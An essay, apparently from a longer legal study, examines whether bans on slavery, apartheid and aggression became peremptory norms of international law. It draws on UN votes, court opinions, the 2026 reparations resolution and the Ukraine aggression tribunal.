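The UN considered the law of this period again on 25 March 2026, exactly 219 years after the British ban received royal assent. Ghana, for the African states, introduced General Assembly resolution 80/250, the *Declaration of the Trafficking of Enslaved Africans and Racialized Chattel Enslavement* (2026). It passed by 123 votes to 3, with 52 abstentions. UN News' *UN resolution urges reparations for slavery's 'historical wrongs'* (2026) lists Argentina, Israel and the United States as the three opponents.

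The resolution declares the trafficking and enslavement of Africans "the gravest crime against humanity" and recognizes that they "constitute violations of jus cogens". It also calls for the return of cultural property and for talks on apologies and compensation. It creates no tribunal and does not name any state as liable.

In the recorded objections, no government defended slavery or denied that international law now forbids it. Several governments disliked the word "gravest". Crepet (2026), speaking for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland in *Explanation of Vote on UN General Assembly A/80/L.48*, said the word had no basis in international law. New Zealand also refused to rank crimes against humanity, and Simpson (2026), in *New Zealand's Explanation of Vote*, added that tribunals or agreed legal forums were better places to pursue reparations.

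The other main objection was to applying law retroactively. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate did not accept that events between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries had violated *jus cogens* "as the term is understood in contemporary international law". The European Union objected to applying rules to a period in which they did not exist. Kariuki, in *UK Explanation of Vote*, went further, maintaining that no recognized source of international law had prohibited slavery or the slave trade until the twentieth century. On this view, Britain owed no reparation for acts that were lawful at the time, and continuing harm could not create an obligation to make it.

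### Judging past acts by the law of their time

Lawyers call the principle behind this objection the intertemporal rule. Max Huber gave its classic statement in the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, where he held that a tribunal must judge an act by the law in force at the time. The case for the rule is strong, because a government can follow only the law that exists, and few borders or treaties would be safe if later generations could declare them unlawful from the beginning. The Vienna Convention follows the same principle, so a new peremptory norm ends a conflicting treaty only from the time the norm emerges.

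But the rule does not settle what the law was at a given date. EJIL: Talk!'s *Analysing Objections to the UN Declaration on the Trafficking of Enslaved Africans* distinguishes the modern category of *jus cogens* from the prohibition of slavery, which could be older. It cites the 1815 declaration and the 1890 Brussels Act as evidence of an emerging customary ban, and finds the American objection strongest for the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and weakest for the nineteenth.

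An arbitration from the 1850s helps to narrow the dates. British officials had freed slaves from American ships, and the owners claimed compensation. The umpire, Joshua Bates, upheld the claims from the years when he considered the slave trade lawful. He rejected the later ones because all civilized nations had prohibited the trade by then. The International Law Commission used the case in 2001 to illustrate the intertemporal rule, which here benefited some slave owners. But Bates treated the slave trade as contrary to the law of nations half a century before Kariuki's date. Britain avoided paying the later claims for that reason, so it is not well placed to argue otherwise. Kariuki's claim is much easier to defend for slavery itself, which several large states still allowed in the 1850s. For the earlier centuries, when most of the victims crossed the Atlantic, *Le Louis* and *The Antelope*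 are hard to rebut.

Some supporters of the resolution deny that the old law should decide the matter. In Verfassungsblog's *Three Lessons from the UN Declaration on Enslavement* (2026), Luis Eslava points out that law helped make slavery possible by turning people into property that owners could inherit and sell. Marshall found the law of nations in the usage of the states that ran the slave trade. The resolution also draws on the Manden Charter of 1235, a West African text that it credits with recognizing a right to life. These points are a good reason to give "it was legal" little moral weight, but they do not show that a contrary rule bound Spain or Britain in 1713.

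A more promising reply concerns what governments do now. In allAfrica's *Present but Displaced* (2026), Solomon Osei Poku separates liability for a completed act from the responsibility of institutions that still hold what the act produced. A museum can return a looted object without anyone applying modern law to the eighteenth century. Sara Wissmann, commenting on the EJIL: Talk! article, suggested a legal version of this argument. A state that fails to deal with racial discrimination today may breach its present duties, whatever the law was when the discrimination began. This claim avoids the intertemporal rule, but it would probably lead to reform of current policy rather than payment for the slave trade itself.

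The vote adds little to the legal case for retroactive liability. The 123 states in favour were about 64 percent of the UN's members, and the abstainers included all 27 EU members, Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan. A majority that lacks nearly all of one region is hard to call "representative" in the Commission's sense. According to Kariuki, Ghana also told other delegations during the negotiations not to read the resolution as a legal document. Peru voted in favour but said that the passages on reparations created no binding obligations.

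The vote is more informative about power. Every government that explained its position condemned slavery, but former slave-trading states such as Britain, France and the Netherlands would not support a text that might make them pay for it. In June, a conference in Ghana called on countries that had benefited from the trade to formally apologize, and sought financial compensation and debt relief, according to The Irish Times' *Push for slave-trade reparations* (2026).

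## Could a majority outlaw apartheid over Western objections?

Apartheid was the system of racial separation and white rule that South Africa's National Party built after it came to power in 1948. Britain had used its navy against the slave trade, but none of the strongest Western states gave the campaign against apartheid similar backing. Newly independent countries and the Soviet bloc led the campaign, and in 1973 they adopted a treaty that made apartheid a crime. Britain and the United States voted against it. But the two sides disagreed about less than the vote suggests, so the case seems a less than ideal test of whether a voting majority can create a peremptory norm.

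### From India's complaint to the Namibia opinion

In June 1946, two years before the National Party took office in South Africa, India asked the General Assembly to discuss the treatment of Indians there. According to AARDi (2021), a site hosted by the Institute for Palestine Studies, a delegation from the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, was among those advising the Indian side during the December debate. South Africa answered that the treatment of its own residents was a domestic matter.

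Giladi, in *Picking Battles*, describes the complaint as a single-issue campaign meant to put pressure on South Africa and win India a role in the world. AARDi finds a wider concern in India's request of July 1948, in which India warned against separate standards for white and non-white races. But India did not get apartheid as a whole onto the agenda until 1952. Giladi explains that by then India had realized it could not demand equality for a small Indian minority and stay silent about the majority.

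On 21 March 1960, police at Sharpeville fired on a crowd protesting against the pass laws, which controlled where Africans could live and work, and killed 69 people. Eleven days later the Security Council passed its first resolution on apartheid, with Britain and France abstaining. The killings explain this resolution better than the growth in UN membership does. The reference publisher EBSCO attributes the UN's harder tone to the African states that joined in 1960 and changed the balance of votes in the Assembly. That is right about the following years, but those states joined from September onwards, after the Council had acted in April.

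The 1965 convention on racial discrimination grew out of a wave of anti-Semitic vandalism. On Christmas Eve 1959, vandals painted anti-Jewish slogans on a synagogue in Cologne, and more than 500 similar incidents in 34 countries followed within two weeks. Jewish organizations pressed the UN for action, but states left a proposed article on anti-Semitism out of the final treaty. Apartheid was the only form of racial discrimination to get its own article. In Article 3, the parties "particularly condemn racial segregation and apartheid" and promise to eradicate such practices in territories under their jurisdiction. BADIL's *The Prohibition of Apartheid in International Law* explains that the drafters named apartheid because it was the official policy of a UN member. Giladi cites a commentator who found this unconvincing and thought politics had decided the text. Both explanations may be true,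 and no state voted against the convention.

In December 1966 the Assembly went further and condemned apartheid as a crime against humanity, a term lawyers knew mainly from the trial of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. But the Assembly cannot legislate, and apartheid's opponents had just failed at the International Court of Justice. Ethiopia and Liberia had sued South Africa there over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, which it had governed since the First World War under a League of Nations mandate. That July the judges split evenly, and the Court's president used his casting vote to dismiss the case without ruling on apartheid.

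The judges got another chance in 1970, when the Security Council asked them about the consequences of South Africa staying in Namibia after the UN ended its mandate. In June 1971 they advised that South Africa's presence was illegal. They also found that distinctions "exclusively based on grounds of race" that deny fundamental human rights are a "flagrant violation" of the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. South Africa had offered evidence about the aims of its policy, but the judges thought the laws themselves were enough to show a violation. Giladi objects that "exclusively" leaves out discrimination that a government can justify partly on other grounds. More important for the history of peremptory norms, the judges found a breach of the Charter but did not decide whether states could agree among themselves to permit apartheid.

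### The 1973 vote and the objections to it

Guinea and the Soviet Union submitted a draft Apartheid Convention in 1971. It covered inhuman acts committed to establish and maintain one racial group's domination over another. Private individuals as well as officials could be guilty, and any state party that obtained jurisdiction over a suspect could try them, wherever the act had taken place.

The Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, approved the text on 26 October 1973 by 93 votes to 1, with 24 abstentions. The record of the UN General Assembly's *2008th meeting* (1973) shows that only Portugal voted against and that Britain and the United States abstained. No Western European state voted in favour. Botswana and Lesotho also abstained, presumably because their economies depended on neighbouring South Africa. The full Assembly adopted the text on 30 November by 91 votes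 to 4, with 26 abstentions. An editorial note to the United Nations' *Convention on the Suppression and Punishment of the Crime of Apartheid* (1974) lists the four opponents as Portugal, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

Almost every Western delegate who explained an abstention in October condemned racial discrimination, and most condemned apartheid by name. Many of their complaints were about the definition. New Zealand thought it covered racial discrimination in general, so that citizens of any country with a racial minority might face prosecution abroad. Spain pointed out that one article made intent part of the crime and another did not. Canada asked who would decide whether the crime had occurred, since there was no international criminal court.

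The Americans worried most about jurisdiction. In the UN General Assembly's *2185th Plenary Meeting* (1973), their delegate, Ferguson, gave the example of an American on holiday abroad who could be extradited to a third country and tried there for something said in the United States. States had accepted such wide jurisdiction only for a few crimes, such as piracy and hijacking. New Zealand asked whether only ministers would be guilty or also civil servants, police officers and members of private organizations, and whether following orders would be a defence. Britain did not accept that apartheid was a crime against humanity, because the term already had a specialized meaning.

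The sponsors had little patience with these objections. The Soviet delegate suggested that a state consider changing its constitution if it conflicted with the convention. Zambia's delegate said that the legal arguments came down to national interests and their ties to South Africa.

The objections were mostly sound as criticism of the drafting. New Zealand had asked for the International Law Commission to examine the text, and the majority had refused. But Costa Rica, Cyprus and Tunisia shared many of the same doubts and voted yes. The doubts also don't explain why Britain and the United States went from abstaining to opposing the convention in five weeks. Ferguson complained that the convention gave new powers to the UN Commission on Human Rights, but Britain had already objected to this in October and still abstained. The amendment the Assembly made before the vote, a Zambian proposal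 on trade unions, had passed without opposition.

Both governments also argued that the convention was unnecessary. In Hansard (1973), the record of the British Parliament, a minister explained that the 1965 convention on racial discrimination, which Britain had ratified, already prohibited every manifestation of apartheid covered by the new one. Ferguson argued much the same, adding that the Genocide Convention covered the worst acts. His argument was weaker because the United States was not yet a party to either treaty. It joined the Genocide Convention in 1988 and the racial discrimination convention in 1994.

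These arguments presuppose that apartheid was illegal. Britain and the United States refused to accept that any state could imprison people for it. A norm can be peremptory without its violation being a crime that every state may prosecute, as with the right of self-determination. Portugal came closer to contesting the prohibition itself, since it complained of interference in the internal affairs of states. The vote therefore shows that a majority could adopt a criminal treaty over Western objections, but not that it could make a norm peremptory over them, because the West had largely conceded the underlying ban.

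Few critics of the United Nations' *International Convention on the Suppression and Punishment of the Crime of Apartheid* have joined it. The convention had 110 parties by June 2026. Ten of the first twenty had communist governments, and only five were African. Of the 24 states that abstained in committee, only Colombia and Lesotho have joined. Ten members of the European Union are parties, all of them formerly communist. Portugal, Britain and the United States have not joined, and neither have several states that voted yes in October, including Indonesia, Morocco and Turkey. Unlike a vote in favour, ratification would have obliged them to prosecute.

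### When the ban became peremptory

The International Law Commission listed the prohibitions of racial discrimination and apartheid among the accepted peremptory norms in its 2001 commentary on state responsibility, and included them in the 2022 annex. The 2001 commentary added that governments at the Vienna conference had generally agreed that these prohibitions were peremptory. If so, they had become peremptory by 1969 at the latest, but that is a generous reading of the conference, since delegates named the norms that suited them and never voted on a list.

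1973 is also an unconvincing date for when the prohibition of apartheid became peremptory, at least if that date rests on the Apartheid Convention. No Western European state voted for the Convention, so its support falls short of the "representative" majority the International Law Commission now requires.

Better evidence comes from 1976, when South Africa declared one of its black "homelands", the Transkei, an independent state. If the Transkei had been a real state, an agreement between two governments would have made millions of black South Africans foreigners in most of their own country. The General Assembly rejected the declaration as invalid by 134 votes to none, with only the United States abstaining, and no UN member except South Africa recognized the Transkei. This response is unusually close to what Article 53 requires, because governments from every region refused to let a formal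 agreement make apartheid lawful. The evidence is not conclusive, because those governments were also concerned with self-determination and South Africa's territorial unity.

Other states also treated South Africa as bound by the ban despite its objections. South Africa had protested since before the custom formed, so it would have had a good claim to exemption as a persistent objector if the ban had been ordinary custom. By 1987 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law US courts often follow, included systematic racial discrimination among violations of *jus cogens*. The ban had therefore probably become peremptory by the late 1970s and almost certainly by the late 1980s, while apartheid was still in force.

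### What changed Western policy

Accepting that apartheid was illegal did not commit Western governments to doing much about it. Kohn reports in *N.Z. votes on South Africa's position in U.N* that 125 states voted in September 1974 to have the Security Council review South Africa's UN membership. New Zealand was one of them, despite its doubts about the convention. Britain, France and the United States abstained, and a month later they vetoed South Africa's expulsion. South Africa was a trading partner and presented itself as a bulwark against communism, and Giladi notes that Britain and the United States protected it politically well into the 1980s. The strong-state version of the power account predicts this response to an ally's breaches.

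The first real shift in the Western position came in 1977. Police had killed hundreds of people after a protest by schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976, and the activist Steve Biko died in custody in September 1977. The three Western powers still vetoed broad sanctions at the end of October, but days later they joined a unanimous vote for a compulsory arms embargo, the first the Council had imposed on a UN member. Even then, the Council identified South Africa's acquisition of arms, not apartheid, as the threat to peace.

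Domestic movements did more than legal argument to change American policy. Students had campaigned for years to make universities sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa, and local governments had followed by selling theirs. In 1986 Congress imposed economic sanctions over President Reagan's veto. A change in strategic interests cannot explain that vote, because the Cold War was not yet over, although South Africa's anti-communism mattered much less as tensions eased over the next few years.

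Western governments were slower to accept apartheid as a crime, and they did so under treaties they had helped to write. Additional Protocol I of 1977, on the protection of war victims, makes practices of apartheid a war crime, but it applies only in armed conflict. Sweden, Norway, Italy and the Netherlands, which had all abstained in 1973, ratified the protocol before 1990. Britain did not do so until 1998.

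That year states adopted the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court and listed apartheid as a crime against humanity, in peacetime as well as war. The definition addressed many of the objections raised in 1973. Prosecutors must prove that there was an "institutionalized regime of systematic oppression and domination" by one racial group over another and that the accused intended to maintain it. The Court can normally act only if the suspect is a national of a member state or the crime took place in one. Every state that had abstained in committee in 1973 later joined, except the United States. Portugal and South Africa also joined, both under new governments.

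Western governments accepted the 1998 text partly because it was better drafted, but by then the apartheid regime had been gone for four years. They risked little by outlawing apartheid, since they would not have to arrest a visiting South African minister for it. It is hard to tell how many would have accepted the same text in 1973.

### Apartheid before the courts

For decades, states made little use of courts against the crime of apartheid. Bassiouni and Derby's *Final Report on the Establishment of an International Criminal Court* set out plans for a tribunal to apply the Apartheid Convention, but governments never created it. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called apartheid a crime against humanity in its 1998 report but said it was not calling for prosecutions. Giladi, writing in about 2016, knew of no case in which a state had charged anyone with the crime.

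In 2021 South African prosecutors charged two former members of the security police with the crime of apartheid over an explosion that killed three student activists in 1982. A Johannesburg judge dismissed the defendants' objections in April 2025 and let the case proceed. South Africa had no law against apartheid in 1982, and joined the Apartheid Convention only in May 2024. To win a conviction, prosecutors would therefore have to show that apartheid was already a crime under customary international law in 1982, nine years after Britain had denied that it was a crime against humanity.

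In *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024), an advisory opinion on the territories Israel has occupied since 1967, the International Court of Justice applied Article 3 of the 1965 convention. The judges asked whether Israel treated Palestinians differently from others and, if so, whether it had a legitimate public aim. Their examples included more than 14,500 Palestinians who had lost their permits to live in East Jerusalem, and West Bank roads that settlers could use freely but Palestinians could not. They concluded that Israel's laws and measures maintained a "near-complete separation" between settlers and Palestinians, and so breached Article 3.

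Longobardo (2025), in *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel*, notes that Article 3 bans both racial segregation and apartheid. The judges did not specify which they had found. Dire Tladi, by then a member of the Court, read the conclusion as a finding of apartheid. His colleague Georg Nolte thought it did not settle the question, and he doubted that the evidence proved the necessary intent. The vagueness probably helped to hold a large majority together. The judges also did not say whether the ban on apartheid is peremptory, although they did say that self-determination is peremptory in cases of foreign occupation.

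### Gender apartheid and the next treaty

Governments are now negotiating a treaty on crimes against humanity, and the General Assembly has called a conference to conclude it in 2028 and 2029. The Commission's 2019 draft takes its definition of apartheid from the Rome Statute. It would also require states to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on their territory, even if the crime took place elsewhere and involved none of their citizens. Western governments that accept these terms will have agreed to much of what Ferguson refused in 1973.

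Afghan women and their supporters want the treaty to cover gender apartheid. The Taliban have barred girls from secondary school and women from most jobs and public places. One proposal would add domination by one gender group over another to the existing definition of apartheid. The main objection is that the law already covers this conduct under the crime of gender persecution, for which the International Criminal Court issued warrants against two Taliban leaders in July 2025. Britain and the United States made the same kind of argument about apartheid. Supporters can reply, as others could then, that persecution can consist of separate acts, whereas apartheid is a whole system of government.

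The proposal is a useful test of Charlesworth and Chinkin's complaint that peremptory norms leave out the wrongs done to women. But its supporters do not yet have a bloc like the one that carried the vote in 1973, and the strength of the treaty they are negotiating is in doubt. In October, Sadat and Radhakrishnan (2026) warned in *Hope* that the treaty's proponents would have to redouble their efforts to make it strong and effective.

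## Does the ban on aggression survive repeated breach?

States have complied with the ban on aggression much less than with the ban on apartheid. By the late 1970s, few governments had practised apartheid and almost none outside South Africa defended it. By contrast, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have invaded another country since 1945, and each can veto the Council's response. Custom depends partly on what states do, so one might expect so many breaches to erode the ban on aggression.

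### When war was lawful

Before the twentieth century, a state could lawfully go to war to enforce a claim. Carnegie Council's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* gives the example of President James Polk, who in 1846 presented war with Mexico as a proper remedy for unpaid debts and other grievances. A conqueror gained legal title to the territory it took, however weak its original complaint, as the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro explain in Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*. A treaty signed at gunpoint was valid, and a neutral country broke the law if it imposed economic sanctions on only one side.

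The League of Nations restricted this right in 1919 without abolishing it. Members had to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and wait three months after the decision before going to war.

In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 27 August 1928, which sixty-three countries eventually joined, states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". The treaty had only two substantive articles. It provided no means of enforcement and did not define war, so a government could fight without declaring one. It did not mention self-defence either, but Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, had assured other governments that each state alone could decide when it needed to defend itself. Britain added that it would tolerate no interference in certain unnamed regions.

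Japan's army seized Manchuria from China in September 1931, and its government called the fighting an incident. Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor, answered that the United States would not recognize any situation or treaty brought about by breaking the Pact. The League soon took the same position. Japan stayed in Manchuria, but it could no longer gain valid title to territory by force. The International Law Commission's 2022 conclusions extend this policy to all peremptory norms. Under these conclusions, no state may recognize as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of such a norm, or help to maintain it.

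### Nuremberg and retroactive punishment

The Kellogg-Briand Pact made war illegal for states but did not provide for punishing individuals. After the Second World War, the Allies nevertheless charged German leaders with crimes against peace, which meant planning or waging a war of aggression or a war in breach of treaties. Defence lawyers objected that no law had made aggression a crime before 1939, but the Nuremberg tribunal convicted twelve men on this charge in 1946.

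The judges replied that those who plan an illegal war, with its terrible consequences, commit a crime. They noted that the Hague Convention of 1907 had also banned certain methods of fighting without mentioning penalties, yet courts had long punished soldiers who used them. They added that the rule against retroactive punishment is a principle of justice, and that it would be more unjust to free men who must have known they were doing wrong than to punish them.

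The comparison with the Hague Convention is weak, because courts had often tried soldiers for war crimes but had never convicted a leader of starting a war. At the Tokyo trial of Japanese leaders, the Indian judge Radhabinod Pal dissented partly because he thought aggressive war was not yet a crime. But that objection applies only to punishment. Germany had joined the Pact, so its invasion of Poland was plainly illegal in 1939. The Nuremberg judges also sentenced nobody to death for aggression alone. They gave Rudolf Hess life imprisonment after convicting him only of crimes against peace and of conspiring to commit them.

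The power account easily explains Nuremberg. One of the judges came from the Soviet Union, which had helped Germany divide Poland and had then attacked Finland, and no Soviet leader stood trial. Still, the General Assembly unanimously affirmed the tribunal's principles in December 1946, so states beyond the four victors accepted them in general terms.

### Force, aggression and the crime of aggression

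The drafters of the UN Charter avoided the problem of undeclared wars by prohibiting the "threat or use of force" in Article 2(4). The Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Governments now very rarely give any other reason for using force, according to *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*.

Aggression covers only the more serious illegal uses of force. The General Assembly adopted a definition without a vote in 1974, mainly to guide the Security Council. Its examples include invasion, bombardment, blockade, and sending armed bands to carry out attacks of comparable gravity. Striking first counts as evidence of aggression, but the Council may find that none occurred, for instance because the incident was too minor.

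The crime of aggression is narrower still, because it concerns the personal guilt of leaders. A state whose border guards fire a few shots into a neighbouring country may have used force illegally without committing aggression. If it sends in a battalion on a doubtful legal theory, it may have committed aggression without any of its leaders being guilty of the crime.

The International Court of Justice relied on differences of gravity in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours and supported the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, where rebels had received weapons from Nicaragua. The court held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, so it does not justify force in self-defence. It also held that the United States had used force illegally by arming and training the Contras, but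 not by funding them.

An American reservation kept the Court from applying the Charter directly, so the judges had to decide whether the ban on force was also customary law. Frequent breaches made that question difficult. The judges answered that practice need not conform perfectly to a rule, provided that states generally treat departures as breaches. A government that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule, whether or not the exception covers what it did. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and the General Assembly then passed its own by 94 votes to 3.

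In 1966 the Commission called the Charter's ban on force a conspicuous example of a peremptory norm, and the *Nicaragua* judges quoted this with apparent approval. The 2022 annex lists the narrower "prohibition of aggression" instead. This version is easier to defend because states make agreements that allow some uses of force. In 2000, for example, African governments gave the African Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide or war crimes. If the ban on every use of force were peremptory, that agreement might be void. Supporters of the broader ban can answer that a state that consents to foreign troops is not a victim of force. But it is less clear whether consent given in an old treaty still counts when the current government objects, an issue Cyprus raised about its guarantors.

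Self-defence raises a similar difficulty. The Commission accepts no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, so self-defence has to be part of the definition of aggression. Any dispute about how far self-defence extends is therefore also a dispute about what the norm forbids. Lawyers do not usually call the duty to punish leaders for the crime of aggression peremptory.

### The Kampala amendments

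The Rome Statute of 1998 named aggression as a crime within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, but the Court could not try anyone for it until its members agreed on a definition. They adopted one at a conference in Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010, as part of a set of amendments to the Statute. The amendments reuse the 1974 list of acts and add two restrictions.

An act of aggression must be a "manifest violation" of the Charter by its character, gravity and scale. This requirement excludes minor clashes and, on the usual reading, cases where the law is seriously in doubt. Some lawyers think it would protect leaders who use force to stop atrocities, as NATO said it was doing when it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's approval. The requirement protects governments that act in good faith when the law is uncertain, but it also gives other governments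 a reason to make the law look uncertain.

The accused must have been able to control or direct the state's political or military action. A private or a colonel who merely joins an invasion does not commit the crime of aggression. American judges in the later Nuremberg trials used a looser test, which could cover people who shaped or influenced policy.

The Court's jurisdiction over aggression is narrower still. The Court can try a non-member's soldiers for war crimes committed on a member's territory, but it cannot try the non-member's leaders for aggression, because Article 15 *bis*(5) exempts nationals of non-members. Members may also opt out. The Security Council can refer a case despite these limits, but any permanent member can veto the referral. When members decided in December 2017 to activate the jurisdiction from 17 July 2018, Britain and France were among those that insisted on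 a further exemption for members that had not ratified the amendments.

A special meeting in New York reviewed these rules in July 2025. Germany, Vanuatu and several others proposed that the Court should be able to prosecute aggression on the same terms as its other crimes, which would have given it jurisdiction over an attack on a ratifying member's territory. Britain, France and Japan, among others, opposed this. Members adopted no amendment and agreed to return to the subject in 2029. Powerful governments seem much more willing to affirm the ban than to let foreign judges apply it to their leaders.

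### Did the law reduce conquest?

Hathaway and Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the Pact changed behaviour as well as law. They examined more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014, and counted a transfer as a conquest if it took place during a militarized conflict or through a lesser degree of force. They gave the main results in their newspaper article and in Jackson, Gorman and colleagues' *Roundtable XXI-15* (2019), a debate about the book.

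| | 1816–1928 | After 1948 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conquests per year** | 1.21 | 0.26 | 79% |
| **Territory conquered per year (km²)** | 295,486 | 14,950 | 95% |
| **A state's yearly risk of suffering a conquest** | 1.33% | 0.17% | 87% |

Between 1929 and 1948, conquest was only slightly less common than before, which suggests that the Pact had little effect. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that other states treated most of these conquests as illegal, and that the Allies reversed nearly all of them after the war. The reversals covered conquests made since 1928, not just those made since 1939, so China recovered Manchuria and Ethiopia regained its independence. But most of the conquerors that had to give up territory had lost the war, while the Soviet Union, which had won, kept large gains. The strong-state version of the power account predicts that too. It explains less well why Britain,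 France and the United States took almost nothing for themselves when nobody could have stopped them.

The political scientist Dan Altman objected that the underlying data omit failed attempts at conquest, as Pezeshk reported in 2017. If an invader loses, the data show no conquest, even though the law did not deter the invasion. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman used new data on both successful and failed attempts. Altman found that attempts to conquer entire states had become rare, but attempts to seize part of a state remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized.

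Altman also found that before 1945, governments often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid a war over it, a tactic known as the *fait accompli*. Altman's book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). That is about 1.6 a year, but it isn't comparable with Hathaway and Shapiro's 0.26, which excludes failed attempts and covers only the years after 1948.

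The two sets of findings are compatible because one measures how often land changed hands and the other measures how often somebody tried to take it. Together they suggest that the law, or whatever else was responsible, discouraged large conquests much more than small ones.

It is harder to say whether the law caused the decline in conquest. In *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, the historian Nicholas Mulder points out that conquest had nearly stopped by March 1921, seven years before the Pact. He counts seventeen transfers and four exchanges of territory between then and April 1928, only two of which involved force. The United States annexed a Pacific reef and Lithuania took the Klaipėda region on the Baltic, together some 2,850 square kilometres. Hathaway and Shapiro's long first period, which ends in 1928, hides this lull. Conquest resumed in the 1930s, after the Pact, and Mulder connects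 its return with the collapse of world trade.

Mulder also thinks the great powers gave up little in 1928, because they already held their empires and a ban on further conquest protected them against newcomers. Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge in the book that this was part of the Pact's appeal. In *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) looks for restraint even earlier, among the imperial powers of the nineteenth century. If these accounts are right, the ban began partly as an agreement among conquerors, though later generations may have understood it differently.

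The political scientist John Mueller argued in the roundtable that the First World War had already made war unacceptable and that the Pact only put this in writing. Hathaway and Shapiro agree that the war changed attitudes, but doubt that this was enough. They ask why, without the Pact, Stimson would have refused to recognize a conquest in 1932 when states had accepted conquests for centuries. They also reject Mueller's test of whether peace would have come without the Pact, because an outcome can have two causes that would each have been enough alone, as when two fires burn down a house.

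That is a fair point about causes in general, but it makes the Pact's own contribution almost impossible to measure. War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law* criticizes the book for not weighing the Pact against other explanations of the post-war peace or examining how they interact. Nuclear weapons and trade are obvious candidates, and Pezeshk cites scholars who would start the story with the Charter in 1945. Hathaway and Shapiro's best evidence is about attitudes. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, other governments condemned the annexation as illegal rather than unprofitable, and imposed sanctions. This shows that states believe in the ban, and non-recognition presumably makes conquest less rewarding, but it does not show that the ban accounts for most of the decline.

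### The tribunal for Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 exposed the limits of the Kampala amendments. The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, not the decision to invade. Ukraine joined the Court in January 2025, but Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (2026) explains that the Court still could not prosecute him for the invasion, because Russia is not a member and can veto any Security Council referral.

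Ukraine therefore signed an agreement with the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, on 25 June 2025 to establish a special tribunal. In May 2026, 36 states and the European Union backed it, as Anderson (2026) reports in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”*. Ukraine's president signed a law on 28 November allowing the country to join the committee that will run the tribunal.

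The tribunal is not yet operating. At least sixteen participants must first complete their domestic procedures, and Ukraine was the tenth state to do so, according to the h.ua news digest *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026), from Ukraine. According to most of the reports it draws on, the tribunal is expected to start work in The Hague in 2027.

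Even then, Putin could not stand trial while in office. The tribunal's statute removes the immunity that protects officials for their official acts, but keeps the personal immunity of a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister. Prosecutors may investigate Putin, draft an indictment and publish the allegations, but a judge cannot confirm the indictment until he leaves office or Russia waives the immunity. An amnesty in a peace agreement would not prevent a later trial. Uribe Bustamante (2026), in *Rethinking Personal Immunities before International Courts*, notes that the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had wanted no personal immunity. Governments chose a more cautious rule, perhaps to protect their own leaders.

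The tribunal's authority is also open to dispute. Manke (2026), in *Realities of War, Ideals of Law*, describes the tribunal as not purely international, purely domestic or a hybrid of the two. Its statute treats its jurisdiction as delegated by Ukraine, which has the power to punish crimes on its own territory. The rival theory is that the international community has its own right to punish such crimes. Schophaus (2026), in *A Significant Precedent*, connects the choice between these theories with the *Monetary Gold* principle, under which the International Court of Justice will not decide a case if it would first have to judge a state that has not consented. The principle is relevant because a judge cannot convict a Russian leader of aggression without finding that Russia committed it.

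Few courts have faced such questions, because prosecutions for aggression have been rare since the 1940s. Ukraine's courts are an exception. They convicted several Russians and Ukrainians of aggression between 2014 and 2022, and have since refined their definition of the crime to fit international law, as Zubova (2026) describes in *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression*.

The tribunal is good evidence that many governments think aggression should be punished, but weaker evidence that this view is shared worldwide. The UN Human Rights Council welcomed the plan in March 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *Protecting the UN Charter Through Accountability* (2026). But the first ten states to complete their procedures are all European, and the tribunal can try only those responsible for aggression against Ukraine.

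### How governments justified force in 2025 and 2026

Governments that use force claim an exception to the ban or ignore it, but they almost never deny that it exists. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, for example, it told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence on behalf of two breakaway regions that it had recognized as states three days earlier. The General Assembly rejected this claim by 141 votes to 5.

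Israel and the United States also cited self-defence when they bombed Iran in June 2025. Their main concern was that Iran, which did not yet have a nuclear weapon, might build one. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia and China condemned the strikes. President Emmanuel Macron of France was unusual in sharing the aim but saying that the American strikes had no legal basis. *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* (Hathaway and Patrick, 2025) includes Iran among the cases in which governments manipulated legal arguments and so made the ban less clear. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack, killed Iran's supreme leader and again relied on self-defence. The Security Council condemned Iran's retaliation against Gulf states in March, but not the attack that preceded it.

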